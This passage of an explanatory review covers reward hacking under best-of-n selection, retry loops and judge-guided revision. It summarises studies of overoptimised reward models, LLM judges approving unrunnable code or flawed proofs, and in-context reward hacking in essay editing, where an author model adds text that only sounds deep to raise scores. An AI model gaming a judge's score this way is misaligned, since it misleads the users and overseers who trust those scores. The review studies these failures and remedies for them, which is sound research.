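Researchers had often seen this pattern before anyone measured it carefully. The usual source for the curve is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (OpenAI, 2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers. Best-of-n then selected the answer that a small model scored highest, and the large model scored the selected answer.

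The large model's score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each small model. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at 20 candidates, it would take nearly 10,000 to bring it back to its starting level. Quality falls much faster in the flood example, because all the errors there have the same very high score.

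Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before selection than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its quality began to fall at almost the same divergence.

The researchers attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Their set-up cannot measure how far the 6-billion-parameter model's scores depart from what people want, so the gap between score and true quality could be larger in practice.

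### Other shapes

Rising and then falling is one of four simple possibilities. Both Yano and colleagues and Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list the same four. In the race between right and wrong answers, two facts determine which one occurs:

| | Right answers have the highest scores in very large samples | Wrong answers have the highest scores in very large samples |
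|---|---|---|
| **A random right answer usually outscores a random wrong one** | Quality keeps rising | Quality rises, then falls |
| **A random wrong answer usually outscores a random right one** | Quality falls, then rises | Quality keeps falling |

A builder who tries two or four candidates learns which row applies but not which column, because the column depends on scores so rare that a small trial will hardly ever include them.

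Khalaf and colleagues also give a theorem that the curve turns at most once, for best-of-n and for other methods that shift probability steadily towards higher scores. They state it for any true quality that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. Suppose the flood example also includes a brilliant draft that turns up once in 100,000, deserves 10 and gets 9.95 from the judge. Average quality then climbs to about 7.8 at 20 candidates, drops to about 0.5 at 5,000 and approaches 10 at a million, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-n, the curve turns at most as many times as average true quality does as the judge's score rises. So if quality improves with the score and then drops near the top, the curve has at most one peak.

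Average performance over many tasks can improve while performance on some of them gets worse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested selection among candidate actions for robots. Across 60 cases with imperfect checkers, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. A perfect checker raised it to 49.8%. But on one group of human-safety tasks, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out this group because it showed the effect strongly, so it is weak evidence of how common such falls are.

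### Selecting less greedily

One remedy is soft best-of-n, in which the scaffold picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score) instead of always taking the top scorer. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the flood example with 1,000 candidates and λ = 1.5, it returns a good draft about 89% of the time, compared with 37% for ordinary selection. The single worthless draft in a typical batch is still much more likely to be picked than any one good draft, but there are about 200 good drafts, and their combined probability is higher. Ordinary selection from 20 candidates does better, at 97%, and needs only a fiftieth as many drafts.

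Khalaf and colleagues call this kind of restraint "hedging" and offer a procedure, HedgeTune, for choosing how much to hedge. The builder collects outputs with both the judge's score and a measure of true quality. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which slightly more selection would neither raise nor lower average true quality. It can set n, the λ of soft best-of-n, or the average number of candidates in Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of candidates for each task. Best-of-Poisson has a single setting and in theory comes very close to the highest average score possible for a given KL divergence.

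The first test of soft selection used 60,000 answers to one prompt, with scores that were accurate except at the top, where higher scores meant lower true quality. Even with only the top 5% reversed, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates. In a more realistic test, small reward models learned from the preferences of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in cases where quality rose and then fell, but the best setting was no selection in cases where the small model disagreed with the larger one throughout.

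The procedure needs measurements of true quality, which a loop with a judge usually lacks. Once a builder has used these measurements to set n or λ, they no longer serve as a held-out check, and an unbiased estimate of the result needs fresh ones. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger language-model judge could supply the measurements. In that case, the tuning protects against errors that the stronger judge doesn't share.

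Yano and colleagues try to avoid such measurements. After at least 32 candidates, their method fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the higher one as right answers and the lower as wrong. It stops sampling once the number of candidates has passed the estimated n*, provided the lower group is more spread out. With the reward model that had shown the most trouble, this improved accuracy on the datasets where more sampling did harm, and saved computation. It did not improve accuracy where more sampling helped. If wrong answers score higher on average, the method confuses the two groups. It would also miss the danger in the flood example, since 97% of batches of 32 contain no worthless draft.

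### Expected reward or win rate

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n is a poor method or merely one that needs careful tuning. The answer depends on how they measure success.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure expected reward, the average true quality of the returned output. They assume that the judge's mean squared error, ε², is small on the generator's ordinary outputs. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, they show that best-of-n falls short of an ideal generator by at most a constant times

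C log(1/ε)/n + √(nε²),

provided n is large enough. C measures how rarely the real generator writes what the ideal one would. The first term shrinks with n, as good outputs become easier to find. The second grows, as selection finds more of the judge's errors. In the flood example, the mean squared error is only about 0.1 on the ten-point scale, but at 1,000 candidates the second term is 9.9 points, nearly the whole scale.

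With the best possible n, the guaranteed shortfall is roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in the worst case. Their own method can reduce the shortfall to ε. If ε is 0.01, the shortfall drops from about 0.05 to 0.01, leaving constants aside. The method sets a cut-off score and makes each output above it more likely in proportion to its distance from the cut-off, so the highest-scoring output is not always chosen. A separate setting limits how far selection can go, so that extra candidates cannot push quality below a guaranteed level. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy with the new method did not fall.

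Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different conclusion by measuring win rate, the chance that the returned output is truly better than a fresh one from the generator, with ties counting half. Even with a perfect judge, the win rate cannot exceed Beirami and colleagues' bound of n/(n + 1), which is 94% for 16 candidates. Sriraman and Block measure the judge's error as the share of random pairs that it puts in the wrong order. They prove that, under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that samples and scores outputs, up to a logarithmic factor.

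They give two reasons for the change. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so there may be no true number for the score to match. Also, doubling every score changes the squared error but not which candidate wins. They add that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did at least as well as the more complicated method, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed.

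The two results are compatible because the worst cases for expected reward involve rare outputs with very large errors, which hardly affect win rate. With 20 candidates, the flood loop returns a worthless draft 2% of the time, which lowers win rate by about two percentage points whether the draft is blank or sends residents towards the water. Expected reward can fall much further if the draft endangers residents. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot whose bad answers are all about equally annoying, but a poor one for an agent that can do serious damage. When every output is either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal by both.

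Both sides agree that too large an n does harm. Sriraman and Block bound the damage to win rate by about n times the share of misordered pairs. For the flood judge, that bound is 0.04 with 20 candidates and 2 with 1,000. Since a win rate can't exceed 1, the second bound guarantees nothing. They propose returning a random candidate from the top 1/M of the batch instead of the highest-scoring one. With 1,000 drafts and M = 20, the scaffold picks among the top 50, of which about 49 are good and one is worthless, so it returns a good draft about 98% of the time. For a fixed M, drawing more candidates no longer increases the damage. The builder still has to choose M, and for this batch M = 1,000 would be ordinary best-of-n again.

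### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Those remedies treat all high scores alike. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of outputs that look unfamiliar, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike its usual inputs. Computer scientists call this approach pessimism because it assumes the worst when there is little evidence.

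The method works as follows:

1. Freeze the reward model and record its internal activations partway through, as it reads ordinary answers from the generator.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict those activations.
3. For each new candidate, measure how wrong the prediction is. A large error suggests an unfamiliar answer.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the candidate's score, and return the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

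Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained the second network only on GSM8K problems. They compared the reward model's score, the penalty alone and the two combined. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
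| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall and raised the peak. Its strength mattered only moderately, and results were best when it had 60% to 80% of the weight. Predicting the activations of a random network worked much less well, so general familiarity was evidently not enough. Most of the useful information came from the features that the reward model itself uses.

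On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. On BigBench-Hard, the answer it scored highest out of 512 was right only 1.7% of the time. The penalty did well there by avoiding the highest-scoring answers, with no information about which answers were correct.

Part of the penalty's benefit may come from checking format rather than reasoning, since training on ordinary answers teaches the second network what the usual format looks like. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first of 1,000, while the adjusted score ranked it 996th. That answer had also ignored the required format for the final number.

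Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty improves on best-of-n by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(log n), but only in a simplified setting where true quality is a linear function of an output's features. In practice, the method needs the judge's internal activations, which developers usually can't see when they use a judge through a commercial service. It also penalises outputs that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

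### Selection compared with training and prompts

A builder can also pursue a higher score by training the generator's weights or by rewriting its standing instructions. In one contract-review system, a revised prompt picked up vocabulary that the judge scored highly. Wahi found in September 2026 that it is only partly right to rank the danger of the three methods by how far each can move the outputs, a ranking that puts training first.

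Distance does limit how much the judge's average error can change. Let the error be the judge's score minus the true quality, and suppose it always lies within a range of width M. Then shifting the output distribution by a KL divergence of D changes the average error by at most M√(D/2), whatever method is used. This limit is loose. For best-of-n, it is 0.56M with 4 candidates and 0.96M with 16. From 20 candidates on, it exceeds M and is no longer informative, because the average error can't change by more than M anyway.

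A limit on the worst case also doesn't show which method will do worse. Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, all worthless. The judge wrongly gives the second a score of 1 and gives the others 0. One method can shift the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280 nats. Another can shift them only to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267, a divergence of 0.013 nats. The first method's divergence is about twenty times as large, but it makes the misjudged output less likely, so the average error falls from 0.333 to 0.15. The second method makes that output more likely, and the average error rises to 0.4.

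*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found a similar mismatch in practice. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to begin harming it. At equal reward-model scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak quality. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, partly because a tiny but well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour.

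If one method can produce everything another can, the broader method's worst case is at least as bad as the narrower one's. But a real search may never find that worst case, so the broader method can still be safer in practice.

Wahi uses an example with five possible outputs to show how results depend on which outputs the judge overrates. Average true quality starts at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge overrates two rare outputs, best-of-n raises quality to 0.68 at 8 candidates, but quality then falls to 0.10 as n grows. A restricted model of prompt changes, which can't concentrate on the rare outputs, ends at 0.60. When the judge instead overrates the most common output, best-of-n lowers quality to 0.18 with just two candidates, and the restricted model ends at 0.04. These are exact calculations on invented numbers, with no language model involved, but they are enough to show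 that the three methods have no fixed ranking.

Builders usually limit prompt changes by counting words or edits, but the mathematical limit applies to changes in the generator's behaviour. A one-line addition can change that behaviour far more than a long one. Capping the size of each revision also leaves the total change uncapped, so many small revisions, each chosen because it raised the judge's score, can together tune the generator closely to what that judge overrates.

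## Experiments that sample many candidates and let a judge choose

Theory shows how selection can go wrong, but whether it does depends on the mistakes real judges make. Researchers have tested this by sampling many candidates from a generator, letting a judge choose or approve, and comparing the outcome with a separate check. In some experiments quality keeps rising with the number of candidates, while in others the judge's approval ends up being a poor indicator of quality.

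### Gains that were still growing at 40 candidates

The most favourable result comes from open-ended questions in medicine and science. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two small generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 200 questions in each subject. Each generator wrote 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers per question. A larger model, either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the scaffold kept the one with the highest score. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, which played no part in the selection, then graded the chosen answer.

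By those grades, the chosen answers beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and n. The average gain rose from 7.8 points (out of 100) with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. The average candidate was no better than a single answer, so the gain came from the judge's choice. The results show no sign of the gain falling by 40 candidates, though in theory it could rise and then fall.

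The judge and the grader used the same rubric, written for that particular question. The experiment shows that a larger model, scoring the criteria one at a time, also gave higher scores to the chosen answers. If the judge had only picked answers with lucky scores, the grader's scores would not have risen. But this doesn't show that the chosen answers were medically better. If a rubric omits a dangerous drug interaction, neither model is likely to deduct marks for it, and if both models accept the same false claim, both give credit for it. One of the judges belongs to the same model family as the grader, although the other judge produced gains too. Ratings by doctors would have tested for shared errors. The judges also had a rubric specific to each question, which many loops lack because few builders write a new one for every request.

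Zhang and colleagues tried two other uses of the same judges. In the first, the judge read one answer, chose up to three improvements from a fixed list of eight, and wrote advice for a single revision. This raised the grade in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, and the Qwen judge's advice always helped more.

The second was beam search, in which the judge scores unfinished answers and the generator continues only the most promising ones. More search helped in every setting, but 7 of the 24 comparisons still ended below a single ordinary answer. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, where a single answer scored 55.1. With four continuations per step and one kept, search scored 40.5 under one judge and 45.7 under the other. With twenty continuations and five kept, it reached 51.0 and 54.8. An unfinished answer gives the judge less to evaluate, and the search can't recover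 a good beginning after dropping it, whereas a scoring mistake in best-of-n affects only the final choice.

### A near-perfect score for code that could not run

In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an earlier evaluation on 421 short Python problems. The generators were Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two further-trained versions of it. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, received the problem, a reference solution and the generator's answer, and labelled the answer "correct" or "incorrect" without running the code.

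In the first run, fewer than 1% of the trained versions' answers were invalid Python. In the second, 63% of one version's answers and 67% of the other's were invalid, usually because of an extra closing bracket. Fetanat could not determine the cause and does not attribute it to gaming. It may have been a fault in how the models were stored or loaded. The failure was still a useful test of the judge, because a good judge's scores should have fallen sharply.

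The table compares the original model with the more badly damaged version. Each cell gives Pass@k, the share of problems with at least one success in k attempts. All the figures come from the same 128 answers per problem.

| Attempts (k) | Judge approves: original / damaged | Judge approves and code parses: original / damaged | Code passes tests: original / damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% / 68.1% | 83.9% / 27.6% | 33.7% / 11.4% |
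| 32 | 96.1% / 94.0% | 96.1% / 58.7% | 42.9% / 24.7% |
| 128 | 97.15% / 96.44% | 97.15% / 66.51% | 44.18% / 28.27% |

With 128 attempts, the judge approved at least one of the damaged model's answers on 96.44% of problems. When Fetanat excluded approvals of code that Python cannot parse, this fell to 66.51%. The judge approved unparseable answers less often than the others (61% versus 83%), but there were so many of them that they received 59% of all approvals. A retry loop that stopped at the first approval would therefore often have returned a program that could not run.

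The test column makes the judge look worse than it was. For 257 of the problems, the tests expected a function name that was missing from the prompt. When Fetanat supplied the names and drew new answers from the original model, its Pass@128 on those problems rose from 12% to 79%. Combined with its results on the other problems, this raises the original model's overall result from 44% to about 85%, closer to the judge's 97%. The missing names do not affect the 66.51%, which depends only on whether the code parses.

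A retry loop reports success if the judge approves at least one attempt. A later attempt can make up for a good answer the judge wrongly rejected, but if the judge wrongly approves a bad answer, the problem counts as solved regardless of later rejections. As attempts multiply, even a low false-positive rate can push every generator's score towards 100%, and the score then no longer distinguishes good generators from bad ones. In the replay, the gap between the original and the damaged model shrank from 16 points at one attempt to 0.7 at 128 when measured by the judge, but only from 22 points to 16 when measured by tests.

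Fetanat then added one extra bracket to about 60% of the original model's answers. This cut the judge's approval rate on a single attempt from 84% to 69%, but its Pass@32 only fell from 96.2% to 96.0%. When nearly every answer had an extra bracket, no program passed the tests, but the judge's Pass@32 was still 91.9%. The judge accepted 60% of the answers with added brackets. If its mistakes had been spread evenly over the problems, it would almost certainly have approved at least one of the 32 answers to every problem. But it rejected all 32 on about 8% of the problems, so its errors depended partly on the problem.

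A syntax check takes almost no compute and would have exposed this failure. It would not catch a program that runs but gives the wrong result.

### A ceiling that no budget removes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied programs that run but are still wrong. It used human-written unit tests, not a language model, to accept or reject programs. The tests came from two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and covered only some of the inputs a program might receive. The held-out check used much larger hidden test suites for the same problems. The generators included Llama, Code Llama, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o, and each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

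Among programs that passed the weak tests, those from weaker generators failed the hidden tests more often. One program, for instance, converted decimal numbers to integers, an error that went undetected because the weak tests contained only integers. Retrying cannot raise the share of passing programs that are correct, and that share limits the accuracy retries can reach. For several weaker models this limit was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have matched GPT-4o. A minority of problems with especially poor tests caused most of the effect, so better tests on those problems would have raised the limit considerably.

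*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) confirmed on three sets of programming problems that a judge is more likely to pass a wrong program if a more capable model wrote it. Both this and the earlier finding can be true, because a strong generator writes so few wrong programs that most of its passing programs are still correct.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong approval does harm. They gave a correct accepted program a value of 1, a wrong accepted program a value of −c, and no answer a value of 0, and ignored the computation used. An attempt is then worth making only if a program that first passes on that attempt has a probability above c/(1 + c) of being correct. That threshold is 50% when c is 1, 80% when c is 4 and 89% when c is 8. The probability that such a program is correct falls with each attempt, as in the earlier arithmetic on late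 passes.

With c at 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in that test. When the penalty for wrong approvals was high enough, the best limit was zero, meaning the generator was not worth using. The best limit was often below ten, but wrong approvals accumulated slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference between model families.

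Passes that come after many attempts are also less reliable in mathematics. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a generator needed before an automatic checker passed one of its answers, then had human experts re-examine a sample of the passes. The experts found a larger share of wrong passes among problems that had needed more attempts. Language models given the same task reported fewer errors than the experts, which is another reason to be cautious about experiments that rely on an LLM grader.

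### Right answers with faulty reasoning

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies "false positives", solutions that reach the right final answer by flawed reasoning. The generators included Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, working on 90 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. A 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among up to 256 solutions, and human annotators checked the chosen solution line by line.

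As n grew, more of the chosen solutions had the right final answer and more passed the human check, but a gap between the two counts remained because the final-answer check still missed some flawed solutions. The flawed share was higher on harder problems, and higher for the general-purpose Llama models than for the models specialised in mathematics. A specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a smaller flawed share than the Llama model with 70 billion.

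Flawed solutions inflated Pass@N the most. Pass@N here counts a problem as solved if any of the N solutions has the right final answer, so one lucky success among many attempts was enough, as it was with the judge's approvals of broken code. By this measure, the generator solved many more problems than the reward model's choices did, but much of that advantage disappeared after the human check.

The annotators were strict and counted a solution as flawed if it jumped to the answer without essential steps, even if nothing it stated was false. Such a solution may be fine for a user who needs only the number, but it is no use to a student or to an agent whose next step depends on the derivation. Neither the open models tested nor GPT-4o could reliably find these flaws, so replacing the annotators with one of those models would have hidden much of the problem. The generators also predate models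 that reason at length before answering, and the gap may differ in size for those.

### Judges that agree on average and choose badly

A builder usually validates a judge by comparing its scores with trusted ratings over a large set of outputs. This can be misleading if the judge will be used for best-of-n selection, which depends entirely on ranking candidates for the same prompt. Suppose a judge scores flood reports for a hundred towns. It may correctly give higher scores to reports on towns with good records than to reports on towns with hardly any. Its scores would then correlate respectably with the trusted ratings, even if it cannot pick the best of four drafts about the same town.

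In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The answers came from Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores across all answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice.

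Landesberg repeated the comparison with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

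The correlation within a prompt was lower for every judge, but a good judge could still choose well. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so the table shows agreement with those scores, not directly with people.

The choice of test answers can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the main judge's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart. In a pilot with 24 prompts, all the candidates came from a single generator, as they usually do in an agent's loop. The overall correlation was 0.70, but selection captured only 2% of the possible improvement. Twenty-four prompts are too few for a firm estimate, but the single-generator case matters most to builders and deserves a larger test.

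Coarse scoring was part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two thirds of the pairs a tie. Asking it which of two answers was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement captured from 21% to 61%. That test involved choosing between two answers and included some easy pairs. In a stricter test with four candidates that also accounted for the tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Rescaling the scores to match the reference scores more closely raised the overall correlation but hardly affected selection, because it leaves the order of the candidates almost unchanged.

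An average can also hide a weak category. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as a judge on 485 pairs of answers. It passed the overall thresholds, but it chose the answer labelled better on only 58 of the 154 items about following precise instructions, with ties counted as misses. The overall result would have misled someone building an agent that mainly has to follow precise instructions.

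Judges seem to find the choice even harder with research agents, which search for sources and write reports. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) took sound runs and planted one small, realistic flaw in each copy, such as a claim that the cited evidence does not support. Fourteen judges scored the original and a flawed copy separately. The best judge gave the original a strictly higher score in 54.5% of cases for flaws in tool use and 47.5% for flaws in the final report. Accuracy fell further when the original had to outscore between four and seven flawed copies at once. Some of that drop is expected because beating every rival is harder than beating one, but best-of-n also requires a good candidate to beat every rival.

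A judge can even do worse than no judge. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge chose among four answers to each of 30 questions that required combining several facts. Its choices were right on 3 questions, the most common answer on 6 and the first answer on 4. The judge got only one fewer question right than the first answer, which proves little about whether judging hurts. The result does show that a judge can appear to work while choosing badly, since this one returned a well-formed preference every time.

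### More judging of the same candidates

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge chooses better if it looks again. Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each wrote 128 answers to problems in mathematics, programming and puzzles, then judged their own answers repeatedly. The held-out check was the known solution or a set of tests.

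For any pair consisting of one right and one wrong answer, let p be the probability that the judging procedure ranks the wrong one at least as high. Buvanesh and colleagues split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If p is 0.3, they are 0.09 and 0.21, so most of the error is inconsistency, and averaging more verdicts can help. If the judge always prefers the wrong answer, then p is 1, the variance is zero, and averaging changes nothing.

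More judging reduced the variance, as expected, but the bias usually fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough judging, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Their best method, which scores random groups of four answers together, improved peak accuracy by 2 to 7 points on the mathematics and puzzle problems. Its accuracy still levelled off, on average, 14.3 points below what a judge would reach by picking a right answer whenever the 128 answers included one.

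Frontier models leave similar room for better selection. Buvanesh and colleagues report results on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks for agents that work at a command line. Counting a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded, rather than giving the model a single attempt, raised the share solved by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. A builder can get that gain only with a judge that recognises a successful attempt.

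More evidence of the same kind may not help either. *Verification Trap* (2026) used model-written tests to select among 64 programs for tasks that contained a false premise. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed the rate of wrong choices on one set of problems and lowered it by about three points at most on another. The tests also reflected the false premise. Majority voting has a similar limit. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that more samples make the vote settle on the generator's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

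### What separates the gains from the losses

The result depends heavily on how often the generator succeeds at the particular task, which its average accuracy can conceal. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On those 44, further sampling gave the judge almost only wrong answers. In the favourable experiment, by contrast, the grader gave partial credit on medical and scientific questions, so almost any batch contained some answers that were better than others, and the judge had a useful choice even when the generator was weak.

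Partial credit also limited the penalty for mistakes, since picking the second-best medical answer lost the judge only a few rubric points. A wrong program that reaches users can do far more harm than a right one does good. In that case, under Stroebl and colleagues' rule, a builder should accept a pass only from a judge whose passes are nearly always right.

How often its passes are right depends on how the scaffold uses the scores. In a retry loop, what matters is the average accuracy of everything the judge accepts. Iyengar shows that best-of-n with many candidates depends instead on the judge's accuracy among its very highest scores. These can be far apart. Suppose a generator is right half the time and the judge sorts its drafts like this:

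| Judge's verdict | Share of all drafts | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 4% | 50% |
| Ordinary pass | 46% | 87% |
| Fail | 50% | 16% |

A retry loop is right 84% of the time, the share of passing drafts that are right. Best-of-n is right about 78% of the time with five candidates but only 51% with a hundred, because nearly every batch of that size contains a draft with the top score. If a wrong output does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the retry loop is worth running and best-of-100 does more harm than good. With another judge, best-of-n could be more accurate than the retry loop, since the top scores may well be the most reliable.

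On one set of competition problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Making fewer attempts limits the harm from such errors. In Iyengar's analysis of accept-or-reject judges, approving wrong answers lowers the success rate after N attempts by at most N times the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points after five attempts, but after a hundred attempts the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing.

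Iyengar proposes using a small labelled trial, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, to choose the number of samples, the generators and the pass mark. On new tasks this came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. For best-of-n, the trial has to include enough of the drafts that the judge scored highest. In the example above, a random sample of 100 drafts contains only about four of them, too few to reveal that half are wrong. A builder who instead runs the selection at the intended n and checks 100 winners by hand will see the problem.

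## Experiments in which the judge's feedback guides revision

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), a benchmark for language-model judges, points out that in a refinement loop the judge's comments change what the generator writes. The loop can therefore produce drafts that the generator would almost never write without them, whereas best-of-n only changes how often the generator's ordinary drafts are returned.

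Suppose the judge of the flood report rewards ten features, and an ordinary draft has each of them with probability 0.3, independently. About one draft in 170,000 has all ten. Now suppose the judge names the missing features, and in each revision the generator adds each missing one with probability one half and keeps those already present. After five revisions, 80% of reports have all ten. If nine of the features are real improvements and the tenth is a confident table of invented figures, the loop is as likely to add the table as any of the improvements, and the share of reports containing it rises from 30% to 98%.

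Undetected mistakes also accumulate, because each revision starts from the last draft. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), when a loop revised answers without a judge to reject bad revisions, the ninth answer beat the sixth only 40% of the time.

### The essay-editing experiment

Jane Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether score and quality diverge over successive rounds. They used 23 personal essays that people wrote for college applications. One copy of a language model acted as the judge. It scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested changes. A second copy, the author, then rewrote the essay. Both copies had the same rubric, and the loop ran for five rounds. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

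The judge and the author could each see either one or three earlier rounds of the exchange, which made four settings and 92 sequences of essays per model. A control judge with the same model and rubric scored each essay without seeing the history, and the author never saw its scores. Ratings from 23 hired annotators stood in for true quality. All were native English speakers with a degree or teaching job in the humanities. Three of them rated each essay, and nobody rated two versions from the same sequence.

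With GPT-3.5, the loop's judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores for the revised essays then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The control judge's scores stayed close to the annotators'. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade these essays about as people did, but not when it was the judge in the loop. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, meaning that the score stops measuring what it was meant to measure because of the text the models read, with no change to their weights.

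The judge and the human annotators kept agreeing on only one rubric item, conventions, where both sets of scores continued to rise. On the other items, the human ratings stalled after the first revision or fell later. A comment about a missing comma identifies a specific error to fix, but an author can respond to a request for depth with sentences that only sound deep.

In a published GPT-3.5 run, the original essay, about leading a school choral-speaking team, ended with a joke about finishing in the top three. The judge asked for deeper reflection, the author added two sentences about trust and collaboration after the joke, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. In an earlier revision, the author had replaced "a shadow enveloping me" with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment", and the detail score rose from 5 to 8. When the author later returned the text unchanged, the detail score dropped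 from 9 to 7, so some of the movement was random.

GPT-4's scores were also higher than the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose towards the end and the gap was smaller. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two models made by the same company.

### What shared history explains

With GPT-3.5, the gap appeared when the judge and author were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds each than with one. When one was given three rounds and the other was given only one, the gap was not statistically significant.

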